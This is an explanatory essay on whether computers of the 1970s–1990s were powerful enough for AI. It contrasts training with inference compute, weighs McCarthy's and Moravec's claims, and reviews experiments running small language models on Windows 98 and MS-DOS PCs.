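# Training compute, inference compute and the claim that older computers were adequate for AI

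## The two costs of a trained model, and what old computers could do

The hardware-sufficiency claim is that the computers of some past date were already powerful enough for artificial intelligence (AI), and that only the right program was missing. In a well-known version, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, claimed that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Others have said the same of the personal computers of the 1990s. If the claim is true, AI progressed slowly for several decades because researchers lacked the right ideas, and faster chips explain little of what came later. Otherwise, even researchers with the right ideas would have had to wait for better machines.

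Developers train modern AI models on vast quantities of text, using far more arithmetic than any old computer could have supplied. This seems at first to refute the hardware-sufficiency claim. The rescue argument is that the claim is true of running a trained model, even if it is false of training one. Running a finished model takes only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, so an old machine might have run one if somebody had supplied it, perhaps on a reel of tape. How far this argument rescues the claim depends on the size of that fraction and on what the person making the claim meant by "the program".

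### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, nearly all of them multiplications and additions, that turns one list of numbers into another. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in that sequence. Changing only these numbers can turn a network that produces gibberish into one that produces grammatical English. A computer must store the parameters to run the network.

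A language model is a neural network for text. Software cuts the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a 100-word reply takes about 130 passes through the network. Running a trained network in this way is called inference, and inference compute is the arithmetic needed to produce an output.

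Training sets the network's parameters, which usually start out as random numbers. The software feeds in real text and compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in the better direction. It repeats this over the whole body of training text. Training compute is the total arithmetic used to adjust the parameters until the network performs well.

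The unit for both training and inference compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine performs each second. The usual measure for older computers is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS is a less precise measure of arithmetic speed because an instruction may only move a number from one place to another, and a machine without floating-point hardware needs many instructions for a single FLOP.

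### The two estimates

A dense language model uses every parameter to process every token. If such a model has N parameters and is trained on D tokens, two estimates follow from counting.

In each layer of the network, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. One pass through all the layers of a network with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP and produces one new token.

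Training begins with the same pass and then works backwards from the error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out the calculus. If a layer turns its input x into y = xW, where W is the layer's table of parameters and L is the error, the software needs two further products:

- ∂L/∂W = xᵀ(∂L/∂y), which gives the direction in which to move each parameter;
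- ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)Wᵀ, which carries the error back to the layer before.

Each of these takes another two operations per parameter. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, the two passes together take 6N, and training takes about 6ND FLOP. Both estimates appear in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use the factor of 6, for instance in *ScAn-Bench* (2026).

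Training a model takes about 6ND / 2N = 3D times as much compute as producing one token. This ratio depends on the amount of training text, D, but not on the number of parameters, N, so shrinking a network reduces the compute needed for both without changing the ratio.

If a network has 1 million parameters and a machine performs 1 million operations a second, generating one token takes 2 million operations, or 2 seconds. A sentence of twenty words would take just under a minute, which is slow but usable. Training the network on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 1,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 600 million seconds, which is about 19 years. In its most favourable form, the rescue argument is that such a machine could run a model at a tolerable speed but would be far too slow to train it.

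The factor of 3D compares the compute for training with the compute for generating a single token, but replies usually contain many tokens. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the ratio falls from 300 million to 300,000. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, lowers the ratio per answer further.

Both estimates also leave things out. Attention, the step in which a network relates each token to earlier ones, involves arithmetic that the parameter count does not capture. How To Scale Your Model puts the point at which it overtakes the rest of the training arithmetic at a text length of eight times the network's width (the width being how many numbers represent each token inside the network). For large models that is a distant limit. Very small models, the only kind that an old computer could hold, need more care. *Distillation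 Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a fuller count for one pass:

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width + 2 × vocabulary × width

Here N excludes the table that turns tokens into numbers. For a network of about a million parameters in five layers of width 128, with a context of 256 tokens and a vocabulary of 4,000, the fuller count is 3.3 million operations, compared with 2 million from 2N. So the short formula can leave out about 40% of the arithmetic for tiny networks. The backward pass still takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the ratio remains 3D.

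### Three questions in one

"Was the hardware enough?" combines three questions: whether it was enough to run the program, enough to train it, and enough for people to discover how.

The rescue argument speaks only to running. A yes there is worth something: it shows that no law of computing kept the behaviour off the old machine. It does not show that anyone at the time could have put the behaviour there, because the parameter values have to come from somewhere, and for a language model they come out of 6ND operations. (With a program that people write by hand, the training question falls away and the other two remain.)

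A network can be trained on one computer and run on another. The owner of a home machine could in principle have used a network that a national laboratory had trained. It is therefore fair to judge training by the largest machine of the period that someone could have booked for long enough, and running by whichever machine the claim names.

Research compute is the arithmetic used in the experiments, including failed ones, that people run to find a method that works. No formula like 6ND can estimate it, but recent company accounts give some idea of the proportions. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three AI companies' research and development compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both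 Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use the hardware less efficiently than a final run does, so the imbalance in arithmetic may be smaller. Also, not all the spending outside the final runs went towards discovering a method. But all three companies started from decades of published research, and a company that trails the leaders can copy what already works, whereas a laboratory in 1975 would have had nobody to copy. If it had needed only ten full-size attempts to find a recipe for the million-parameter network above, the 19 years would have become 190. It could have saved time by experimenting on smaller networks, as researchers do now, but it might have missed effects that appear only at larger sizes.

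### Six machines

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold the PDP-11/34 from 1976 as a small computer that several people could share. Computer History Wiki's *PDP-11/34* gives its normal maximum main memory as 248 KB and lists floating-point hardware as an optional extra. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1977) describes DEC's larger PDP-10 as a favourite of AI laboratories and notes that McCarthy advised on the design of its predecessor. Datapro's *Digital Equipment DECsystem-10* (1975) lists one PDP-10 model, the 1040, with 64K to 256K words of memory at 36 bits each, or roughly 0.3 to 1.2 MB. The PDP-10's speed is less certain. Bell and colleagues mention a proposal to join 16 to 32 processors, all more powerful than the latest PDP-10 processor, into a system of over 50 MIPS, or about 1.6 to 3 MIPS each. An actual PDP-10 would have been slower.

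The Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 could finish one addition and one multiplication in every clock period of 12.5 nanoseconds, a peak of 160 million FLOP/s according to *The CRAY-1*. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, had a measured speed of 1,068 billion FLOP/s in the June 1997 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers. TOP500 uses the Linpack benchmark, which solves large systems of equations. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives the original configuration's memory as 1,212 GB, but Oil IT Journal's *Father Christmas visits the DOE* (1997), written while Intel was still assembling the machine, gives 573 GB. The lower figure is more likely for 1997, since Sandia doubled the memory to about 1.2 terabytes in a later upgrade.

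That upgrade also helps to estimate the speed of a home computer. It gave ASCI Red 9,632 Pentium II processors at 333 MHz, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* gives the upgraded machine's speed as 3.1 trillion FLOP/s. Each chip therefore contributed about one floating-point operation per clock cycle, so a 350 MHz Pentium II in a 1998 PC should peak at about 350 million FLOP/s. Intel's 486, introduced in 1989, was far slower at floating-point arithmetic because its floating-point unit needed roughly ten cycles or more for one addition or multiplication.

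The last column of the table gives the time each machine would need for the 6 × 10¹⁴ operations in the worked example, if it ran without stopping and the network fitted in its memory.

| Machine | Arithmetic speed | Main memory | Time for 6 × 10¹⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-11/34 (1976) | a few hundred thousand instructions/s (estimate) | up to 248 KB | many decades |
| PDP-10 (1970s models) | 0.4–2 million instructions/s (estimate) | 0.3–1.2 MB (model 1040) | 10 to 50 years |
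| Cray-1 (1976) | 160 million FLOP/s (peak) | 8 MB | 43 days |
| 486 PC (early 1990s) | 2–5 million FLOP/s (estimate) | 4–16 MB (typical) | 4 to 10 years |
| 350 MHz Pentium II PC (1998) | 350 million FLOP/s (peak, inferred) | 64–128 MB (typical) | 20 days |
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.07 trillion FLOP/s (Linpack) | 573 GB | 9 minutes |

Peak speeds overstate a machine's performance in practice. Even on Linpack, a task that suits supercomputers well, ASCI Red reached only about three quarters of its theoretical maximum. The times for the two DEC machines are also optimistic, because they count each instruction as a whole operation. But the rows differ so much that errors of this size hardly matter. The speeds of "the computers of the 1990s" span a factor of several hundred thousand, so a claim about them means little unless it specifies which computer.

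The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the size of the example model, which was given a million parameters to make the arithmetic easy. How much ability can fit in a small distilled model, one trained to imitate a larger model, is a separate question.

### Why memory can bind first

A PDP-11/34 was fast enough to produce a token from the million-parameter network about every ten seconds, but its memory was too small to hold the network. At four bytes per parameter, a common format, the parameters take up 4 MB. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, might reduce that to 1 MB, still four times the machine's limit. The PDP-10 comes closer. Its full memory of 256K words holds about a million 9-bit bytes, so the quantised parameters would just fit but leave no room for the program. A model also stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed,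 so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For the five-layer network described earlier, these add another 330,000 numbers when the context is full.

A network too large for main memory can be kept on disk, but it then runs much more slowly, because every new token requires every parameter. The Cray-1 could move 80 million words a second between its memory and its processor, but only about half a million a second in from outside. For a network of 10 million parameters, each stored as one 64-bit word, the arithmetic for one token would take an eighth of a second. Only a million of the parameters would fit in memory, and fetching the other 9 million would take 18 seconds.

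Memory speed can limit inference even when the whole model fits in memory. For each token, the processor fetches a parameter, performs two operations with it and does not need it again until the next token. If a machine performs F operations a second and its memory delivers W parameters a second, a model with N parameters takes at least the longer of 2N/F and N/W seconds per token. The Cray-1 is balanced, since its memory delivers 80 million words a second, exactly enough for 160 million operations, but many machines are not. A PDP-10 with mid-1970s core memory needed about a microsecond for each access, so without overlapping its accesses it would have taken about a second just to read a million one-word parameters. A small, fast cache does not help, because the processor uses each parameter only once per token.

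Slow memory limits training less than inference, because the software can push a batch of many tokens through a layer at once and use each parameter it fetches for the whole batch. But training needs far more memory. For every parameter, the software must also hold the computed correction, and many training methods keep one or two further numbers. It must also save the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a large modern model with 4 million tokens in each batch would need about 84 terabytes for those results alone. A smaller batch reduces that figure. So does discarding results and recomputing them, but that takes extra arithmetic, and an old computer has no capacity to spare. A training text of a hundred million English tokens takes up about 400 MB, more than 1,500 times the main memory of a PDP-11/34, so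 the machine would have to read all of it from disk or tape during training.

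## McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough

The best-known statement of the claim that older computers were fast enough for AI is in John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a question-and-answer article for general readers. In answer to whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent, McCarthy wrote that some people think AI needs much faster computers as well as new ideas. His own opinion was that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" and that people only lacked the knowledge of what program to write.

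When McCarthy first claimed that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough, he was referring to machines of about 1969. He made the claim in *What is AI?* (1999), dated 23 November 1999. The machines would be slightly older if the claim goes back to *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (1998), which he deposited in an online archive in February 1998. He last revised the article in November 2007, when 30 years earlier was 1977, but he left the "30" unchanged, and the sentence is word for word the same as in the April 2000 edition, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000).

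The speed of the computers in AI laboratories changed little between 1969 and 1977. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied at McCarthy's laboratory, recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI researchers used PDP-10s, which ran at just under 1 MIPS, for almost all of the 1970s. McCarthy did not say whether he meant machines like these or the supercomputers of the day. The PDP-10 is the natural test of his claim, but anyone who dates the claim to 1977 could also test it against the Cray-1, which was more than a hundred times faster.

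McCarthy made the claim because he believed that programs can do only what their designers understand well enough to write down. He inferred that if people do better than computers at a task, or if computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, the designers do not yet understand how to do the task efficiently. He thought the chess programs of his day were an example, since they substituted computation for understanding. He expected better understanding to produce programs that played at human strength with far less computation.

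This rule makes the claim hard to refute, because any success that used a lot of computing counts as a sign of missing ideas and never as evidence that the computing was necessary.

Other founders of the field held similar views. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but said the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This is weaker than McCarthy's later claim because it allows that hardware was also an obstacle. Minsky went further in the 1990s, writing in Edge's *Smart Machines* that computers were now powerful enough to simulate minds of the kind that Freud and Piaget had theorised about, provided that somebody could describe those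 minds clearly enough to program them. Stephen Wolfram, who was not one of AI's founders, made a similar guess about standard computers in *HAL Isn't Here?*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later made a stronger claim about home computers.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec thought McCarthy and two other founders of AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by imitating only conscious thought. He estimated the computing power a whole mind would need by starting from a part of the nervous system whose work engineers could already reproduce.

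The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the brain through about a million fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The estimate then takes two steps:

- 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, to match the retina;
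- the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS to match the brain.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. He also checked his estimate of the brain's speed against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated Deep Blue at a thirtieth of the brain's speed. This check is weak because it assumes that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec considered plausible but had not measured.

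If the estimate is right, a 1-MIPS PDP-10 was 100 million times too slow, and its memory was too small by nearly the same factor. The PDP-10 would have needed more than three years to do what a brain does in a second. The Cray-1 would have needed about a week, and it also had far too little memory. On this estimate the rescue argument fails, because these machines could not have run the program at a useful speed even if someone had supplied it finished.

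Moravec's estimate is rough. Anders Sandberg, in a comment published with Moravec's essay, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would reduce the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also tried counting the signals between groups of cells in the cortex, which gave 10 billion MIPS. Moravec preferred to scale by volume, arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. Even the lowest of these estimates, 1 million MIPS, is a million times the speed of a PDP-10.

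A better defence of McCarthy is that he thought a machine's intelligence could usefully be organised differently from a person's, whereas Moravec estimated the computing power needed to imitate what brain tissue does. Arithmetic shows how much this difference can matter. Moravec put a person's general calculating ability at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so a tiny computer can outdo a 100-million-MIPS brain at sums. In effect, McCarthy was betting that common sense would turn out to be like arithmetic once somebody understood it, while Moravec was betting that it would be more like vision and would need trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

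Moravec's evidence came mostly from perception and robotics. A vision program could track a white line at 1 MIPS, follow complex patches of grey at 10 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Mobile robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by 1998 they were driving across country. The economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided such fields because they seemed limited by processor speed. These researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, and progress in vision is weak evidence about those problems. Moravec replied that he still saw computer power as the "pacing factor", but he had no comparable series of results for common-sense reasoning, the part of intelligence that McCarthy cared about most.

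### Neither side priced learning

Moravec's 100 million MIPS is the speed needed to run a finished mind, and McCarthy's "fast enough" also refers to running one. Neither covers the computing needed to produce the mind.

Moravec did see that training could be separated from running the trained software. Animals have to learn individually, he wrote, but one robot's learning can be copied to another. He imagined factories training robot software on supercomputers, perhaps with "1,000 times the power" of a robot's own computer, and then copying the results into many robots with modest processors. The rescue argument depends on this division of labour. But the total training compute depends on how long training takes as well as on the ratio of speeds. A single year on such a supercomputer would supply as much arithmetic as a robot's computer performs in 1,000 years.

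When Moravec sketched a simple model of AI progress in reply to Hanson, he left out the compute needed for research. In the model, human-level AI becomes possible in the year when a researcher's computer reaches 100 million MIPS. That happens in year 20 with 1,000 researchers, or in year 14 if ten researchers have the whole budget. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time, so he recognised that discovery takes work, but he measured that work in researchers rather than compute.

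### Programs that people write and programs that training finds

McCarthy had less reason to think about training, because the kind of program he hoped for would not have needed it. In logical AI, the approach he founded, a program stores facts about the world as sentences in a mathematical language and infers which actions will achieve its goals. People have to discover and write down the rules of inference and much of the knowledge. Building such a program mainly takes human thought and labour, which FLOP do not measure.

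Such a reasoning program might also need only a few of its facts for a given question, whereas a dense language model needs every parameter for every token. An old computer could fetch those few facts from disk in a reasonable time. This helps McCarthy's case, although finding the relevant facts is a hard problem.

McCarthy knew that programs could learn, and that one machine could use what another had learned. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1978), a draft for *Collier's Encyclopedia*, he described Arthur Samuel's program for playing checkers (draughts). It evaluated positions using numbers such as the relative values of a king and an ordinary piece. The program went through books of master games and adjusted these numbers to predict as many of the masters' good moves as possible. A company had recently begun selling a version for television sets, "without the learning", which buyers could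 play against without repeating the work that had set its numbers.

But Samuel had written the rest of the program himself. For a modern language model, people write only a fairly short program that defines the network, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model can do. McCarthy did not expect learning to do that much without better ways of representing knowledge. He wrote in 2007 that a program can learn only the facts and behaviours that its formalism can represent, and that nearly all learning systems could represent very little.

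McCarthy did expect a "child machine", which would improve by reading and by learning from experience, to work eventually. His claim would then have to cover training, because the old computer would have to do the learning too. A 1-MIPS machine would need at least 19 years just to train the million-parameter network described earlier. A child machine running on a PDP-10 would have to learn far more from each operation than such a network does.

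Slow computers may also have made hand-written programs look like the natural route to AI, because a researcher with a PDP-10 would have had little chance to see trained programs do better. Moravec observed that the best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully written by hand. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at around 10 MIPS and still relied mainly on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned letter shapes entirely from examples.

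### Does the rescue argument save McCarthy?

Taken literally, McCarthy's claim is that an adequate program for the old machines exists, even though nobody knows it. A PDP-10 with its full 256K words of memory holds about 9.4 million bits, which can be set in about 2^9,400,000 ways. On this reading, McCarthy is right if at least one of these settings makes the machine intelligent at a usable speed, whether a person wrote it or a training run on a later supercomputer found it.

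On this reading, the rescue argument works, at least in principle. If a trained network fits on the machine, the claim is true for whatever that network can do. Moravec's estimate makes a human-level program look unlikely but cannot rule one out, and there are too many combinations to test. The claim therefore cannot be refuted, but we learn little from it until somebody produces the program.

McCarthy also claimed that a lack of understanding had held AI back. Suppose the researchers of 1969 had been given every idea in the field today but none of the hardware. If the only known way to get the program is a training run that their computers could not complete, they would still not have had it. Hardware would then have been an obstacle in its own right, and McCarthy's explanation would be wrong or at best incomplete.

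The mistake may have had practical consequences. According to Moravec, AI laboratories made do with about 1 MIPS for so long mainly because they lacked money, but also, to a lesser extent, because McCarthy and others did not think they needed more.

Pointing to a trained network can also make McCarthy's claim true only by abandoning his reason for believing it. The network's developers know how to train it, but they cannot write down most of the mechanisms by which it works, and by McCarthy's own rule the heavy computing shows that they lack understanding.

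His defenders can reply that a better theory might have made the training run unnecessary. Perhaps people could have written directly what training finds through a large amount of computation, in which case the computers of 1969 would have been enough both to develop the program and to run it. Better algorithms have certainly reduced the need for computation before. McCarthy described a chess program that considered seven moves, seven replies to each, and so on for four turns, which made 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 final positions. Its author, a chess master, had not noticed that most of them were irrelevant. Once one reply refutes a move, the program doesn't need to examine the others. Alpha-beta pruning, as this method is now called, cuts the 2,401 positions to 97 without changing the result if the moves are in the best order.

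McCarthy thought the missing ideas might look obvious in hindsight. In a video clip, *John McCarthy: AI will be simple*, he said that the hardest part of writing a future AI textbook would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. He pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers, but George Boole didn't invent propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", until 150 years later.

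This is a reason to take the reply seriously, but it is not evidence that such a theory exists. In his notes for an interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), McCarthy wrote that researchers had not yet even formulated some of the conceptual problems, and that human-level AI might take "between 5 and 500 years". Twenty years later he still considered common sense the area in which AI was furthest from human level. He called Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer everyday knowledge, a "large but spotty" collection of facts.

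Researchers with a theory of reasoning would still have needed a way to give a computer knowledge. In 1978 McCarthy discussed the idea of teaching a computer English and then letting it read textbooks and encyclopedias. He wrote that the computer would need some initial knowledge to understand what it read, and that nobody had found a general enough way to provide it.

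## Language models run on Windows 98 and MS-DOS computers

Personal computers from the 1990s are easier to test than a PDP-10, because anyone who can get a trained language model onto one can measure how fast it runs. McCarthy's claim can't be tested on a PDP-10 because nobody has the program he had in mind.

A small version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, ran on a 26-year-old PC with Windows 98 and 128 MB of memory. In 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen concluded from this test that "We could have been talking to our computers for 30 years now." Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model* quotes the remark and connects it to an experiment by EXO Labs, a company that wants AI models to run on people's own devices instead of in data centres. This is probably the test he meant, although he spoke of a Dell and EXO Labs used an Elonex.

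### Speeds on the old machines

EXO Labs bought its PC on eBay for £118.88 and published the results in December 2024. Tom's Hardware identifies the processor as a 350 MHz Pentium II. EXO Labs adapted llama2.c, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs Llama 2 models using about 700 lines of C. It compiled the adapted program on the PC itself with Borland C++ 5.02, a compiler about as old as the machine. The main change was to declare all variables at the start of each function, as older versions of C require.

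A programmer in 1998 could therefore have typed in and compiled this code with the tools of the day, but nobody had the parameter file. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* gives speeds of 39.31 tokens a second for a model with 260,000 parameters and 1.03 for one with 15 million.

In April 2025 Yeo Kheng Meng, a retrocomputing enthusiast, published a version of llama2.c for MS-DOS, the operating system that most PCs used before Windows 95. He timed models on several machines, the oldest of them a 486 at 66 MHz. His program loads the whole model into memory before running it. The 15-million-parameter file that Karpathy uploaded is 61 MB, about twice the memory of Yeo's 486, so he got only one result on that machine.

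The table turns the speeds into waiting times for an answer of 200 tokens.

| Computer | Parameters | Tokens a second | Time for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz, 32 MB (1990s) | 260,000 | 2.08 | 96 seconds |
| Pentium MMX laptop, 200 MHz, 96 MB (1996) | 260,000 | 15.32 | 13 seconds |
| Pentium MMX laptop | 15 million | 0.43 | 7¾ minutes |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz, 128 MB (1998) | 260,000 | 39.31 | 5 seconds |
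| Pentium II | 15 million | 1.03 | 3¼ minutes |
| Pentium II | 1 billion (Llama 3.2 1B) | 0.0093 (estimate) | 6 hours |
| Pentium III, 667 MHz, 512 MB (2001) | 15 million | 2.35 | 85 seconds |
| Pentium III | 42 million | 0.89 | 3¾ minutes |

The smallest model writes more slowly than its token speeds suggest, because its tokens are shorter than usual. Its vocabulary has only 512 tokens, so most words take more than one. In a sample that Karpathy published, 257 tokens make about 120 words. At that ratio, the 486 produced roughly one word a second.

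None of this code came close to the limits of the hardware. At two operations per parameter per token, a 15-million-parameter model generating 1.03 tokens a second performs about 31 million operations a second, less than a tenth of the Pentium II's peak. Carefully tuned code would probably have run several times faster.

### The six-hour answer

Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta released in 2024, is the only model in the table that can hold an ordinary conversation, but nobody ran the whole model on the Pentium II. According to a footnote in EXO Labs' account, the figure of 0.0093 tokens a second is an estimate. The company timed a piece of the model small enough to fit in memory, measured how fast the disk could be read, and combined the two measurements. It was still extending its program to run larger models from disk and test the estimate.

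Two press reports omitted that footnote. PC Gamer's *Blasting AI into the past* described a 1-billion-parameter model that "spits out 0.0093 Tokens per second", and TechSpot wrote that the model "barely managed" that speed on the old hardware. Hackaday's *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* gave only the two measured speeds. Readers of the first two reports would have thought that a modern conversational model had actually run on a Windows 98 PC.

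EXO Labs' estimate works out at 107 seconds per token, which is the right order of magnitude but possibly too fast. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up 4 GB, and a hard disk reading 10 MB a second, a reasonable speed for 1998, would need nearly seven minutes to read it once. EXO Labs must have assumed a faster disk or a more compact format.

More memory would have helped less than one might expect. At the speed the Pentium II reached with the 15-million-parameter model, the arithmetic for a billion parameters takes about 65 seconds per token, so an answer of 200 tokens would still take more than three and a half hours with the whole model in memory. At the chip's peak floating-point speed, the answer would take 19 minutes. (Quantised parameters might improve on that, because the Pentium II also had integer instructions that handle several small numbers at once.)

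These times also don't include processing the user's question, which the model must do before it can reply. At the estimated speed, a 20-token question would add another 36 minutes.

### What the small models can write

Karpathy trained the two small models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research had created to find out how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. Models of about 125 million parameters, trained on text from the internet, rarely produced more than a few coherent words. Eldan and Li suspected in *TinyStories* (2023) that the breadth of the text was the cause. A network trained on Wikipedia has to learn many facts as well as grammar, and a small one may not have room for both.

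Eldan and Li therefore asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two much larger models from OpenAI, to write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would understand. Without further instructions, the large models kept producing very similar stories. To vary them, Eldan and Li drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words and required each story to use all three. They also asked for randomly chosen features, such as dialogue or a bad ending.

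GPT-4 then marked the small models' work as a teacher might. Each model completed about 50 unfinished stories ten times over, and GPT-4 gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. These are some of the results:

| Model | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64, 8 layers | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories, width 128, 8 layers | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| TinyStories, width 256, 8 layers | 7.7 | 8.0 |
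| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters, internet text | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

So a network can learn grammar while still fairly small, but it must be larger to keep track of a story. GPT-4's marks should be treated with some caution, because it had helped write the stories the small models learned from and may have favoured their style. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, was also at a disadvantage because it had not been trained specifically on children's stories.

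Karpathy's smallest model belongs near the top row. It has five layers and the same width of 64, but fewer parameters than Eldan and Li's network of that width, mainly because its vocabulary is much smaller. Its faults are easy to see in the sample on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The story begins well enough, with a girl called Lily who sees a red ball in the park that is "too high". Lily then tells someone that she wants to play with their ball but cannot find it, and the phrase "know what to do" appears four times within a few lines. In a second sample, generated with more random token choices, a boy takes "a deep breath on a spoon". Karpathy commented that one can't expect too much from 260,000 parameters and that he was "mildly shocked" it worked this well.

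The 15-million-parameter model is closer to Eldan and Li's networks of width 256, which usually keep to the plot but can still fail at things any conversation requires. In one of Eldan and Li's tests, a girl introduces herself to Alice and Jack and asks their names. A network of 2.5 million parameters had Alice say her name was Daisy, while one of 33 million had her give both names correctly. In another test, Lily's mother refuses to let her have a dog, and the prompt ends with "so instead she asked". The smaller network had Lily ask her mother for a dog, and the larger one had her ask her father for a cat.

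Even a perfect TinyStories model would be poor at conversation. It has learned to continue stories, so it would probably respond to a question with a piece of a story. Eldan and Li trained some models to follow instructions, but the instructions concerned only the story: words or a sentence to include, features such as a plot twist, or a summary of the plot. The models have roughly a small child's knowledge of the world, and no knowledge of anything the stories leave out.

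### What the small models cost to train

Karpathy's settings allow an estimate of the training compute for the smallest model. It trained for 100,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 512 tokens, or 6.55 billion tokens in all. The estimate of 6ND is then

6 × 260,000 × 6.55 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The fuller count given earlier includes attention, which makes a difference in a network this small, and raises the total to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶. Karpathy recalled that training took around ten minutes on an A100, a modern AI chip, though he put a question mark after the figure.

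Using the lower total, the Pentium II would have needed 11 months to train the model at its peak speed, or 16 years at the speed it reached when running the same model. The 486 would have needed about 300 years at the speed Yeo measured. Neither computer was a realistic choice for training. The supercomputer ASCI Red could have done it in under three hours at its Linpack speed, so the largest machines of 1997 could do enough arithmetic to train this model as well as run it.

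The larger model's training compute is harder to estimate. If it also trained on 6.55 billion tokens, the total would be about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is 54 years on the Pentium II at peak speed or about a week on ASCI Red. Eldan and Li's account supports a modest figure, since they trained networks of up to about 35 million parameters on a single graphics chip in at most 30 hours each.

But these estimates assume the stories already exist, and no computer in the 1990s could have generated them. TinyStories contains roughly 500 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, but if it had the 175 billion parameters of its predecessor GPT-3, generating that much text would take about 1.75 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 17,000 times as much as training the 260,000-parameter model on it. That excludes the much larger amount of compute needed to train GPT-3.5.

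A laboratory in 1997 could have tried using real children's books instead. It would have needed several hundred thousand picture books to match the quantity of text, though such a small network might have managed with fewer. It would also have needed a reason to try, which Eldan and Li had because small versions of larger models had failed. They chose their vocabulary and method after years of experience with those larger models.

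### Thirty years of talking computers

Andreessen's 30-year period starts in 1995, three years before the PC in the experiment. A typical home computer in 1995 had a 486 or an early Pentium and far less than 128 MB of memory. The evidence for such a machine comes from Yeo's 486, which produced one word a second using a model that cannot keep track of a red ball for a whole paragraph.

The Pentium II is better evidence that older computers were adequate for AI, but still not good evidence. The 260,000-parameter model was much faster than speech, which runs at about 150 words a minute. The 15-million-parameter model produced about 46 words a minute, roughly the speed of an ordinary typist, which would be quite tolerable in a typed exchange. Neither model can hold a conversation, however. Llama 3.2 1B can, but EXO Labs estimated that it would have produced a word about every two and a half minutes.

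One could still defend a weaker version of the remark. If the estimate is right, a 1998 home PC with enough disk space could have produced a sensible paragraph overnight if it had been supplied with the model's parameters, which would have astonished people at the time. But Andreessen said "talking", and getting one reply a day is more like exchanging letters than having a conversation.

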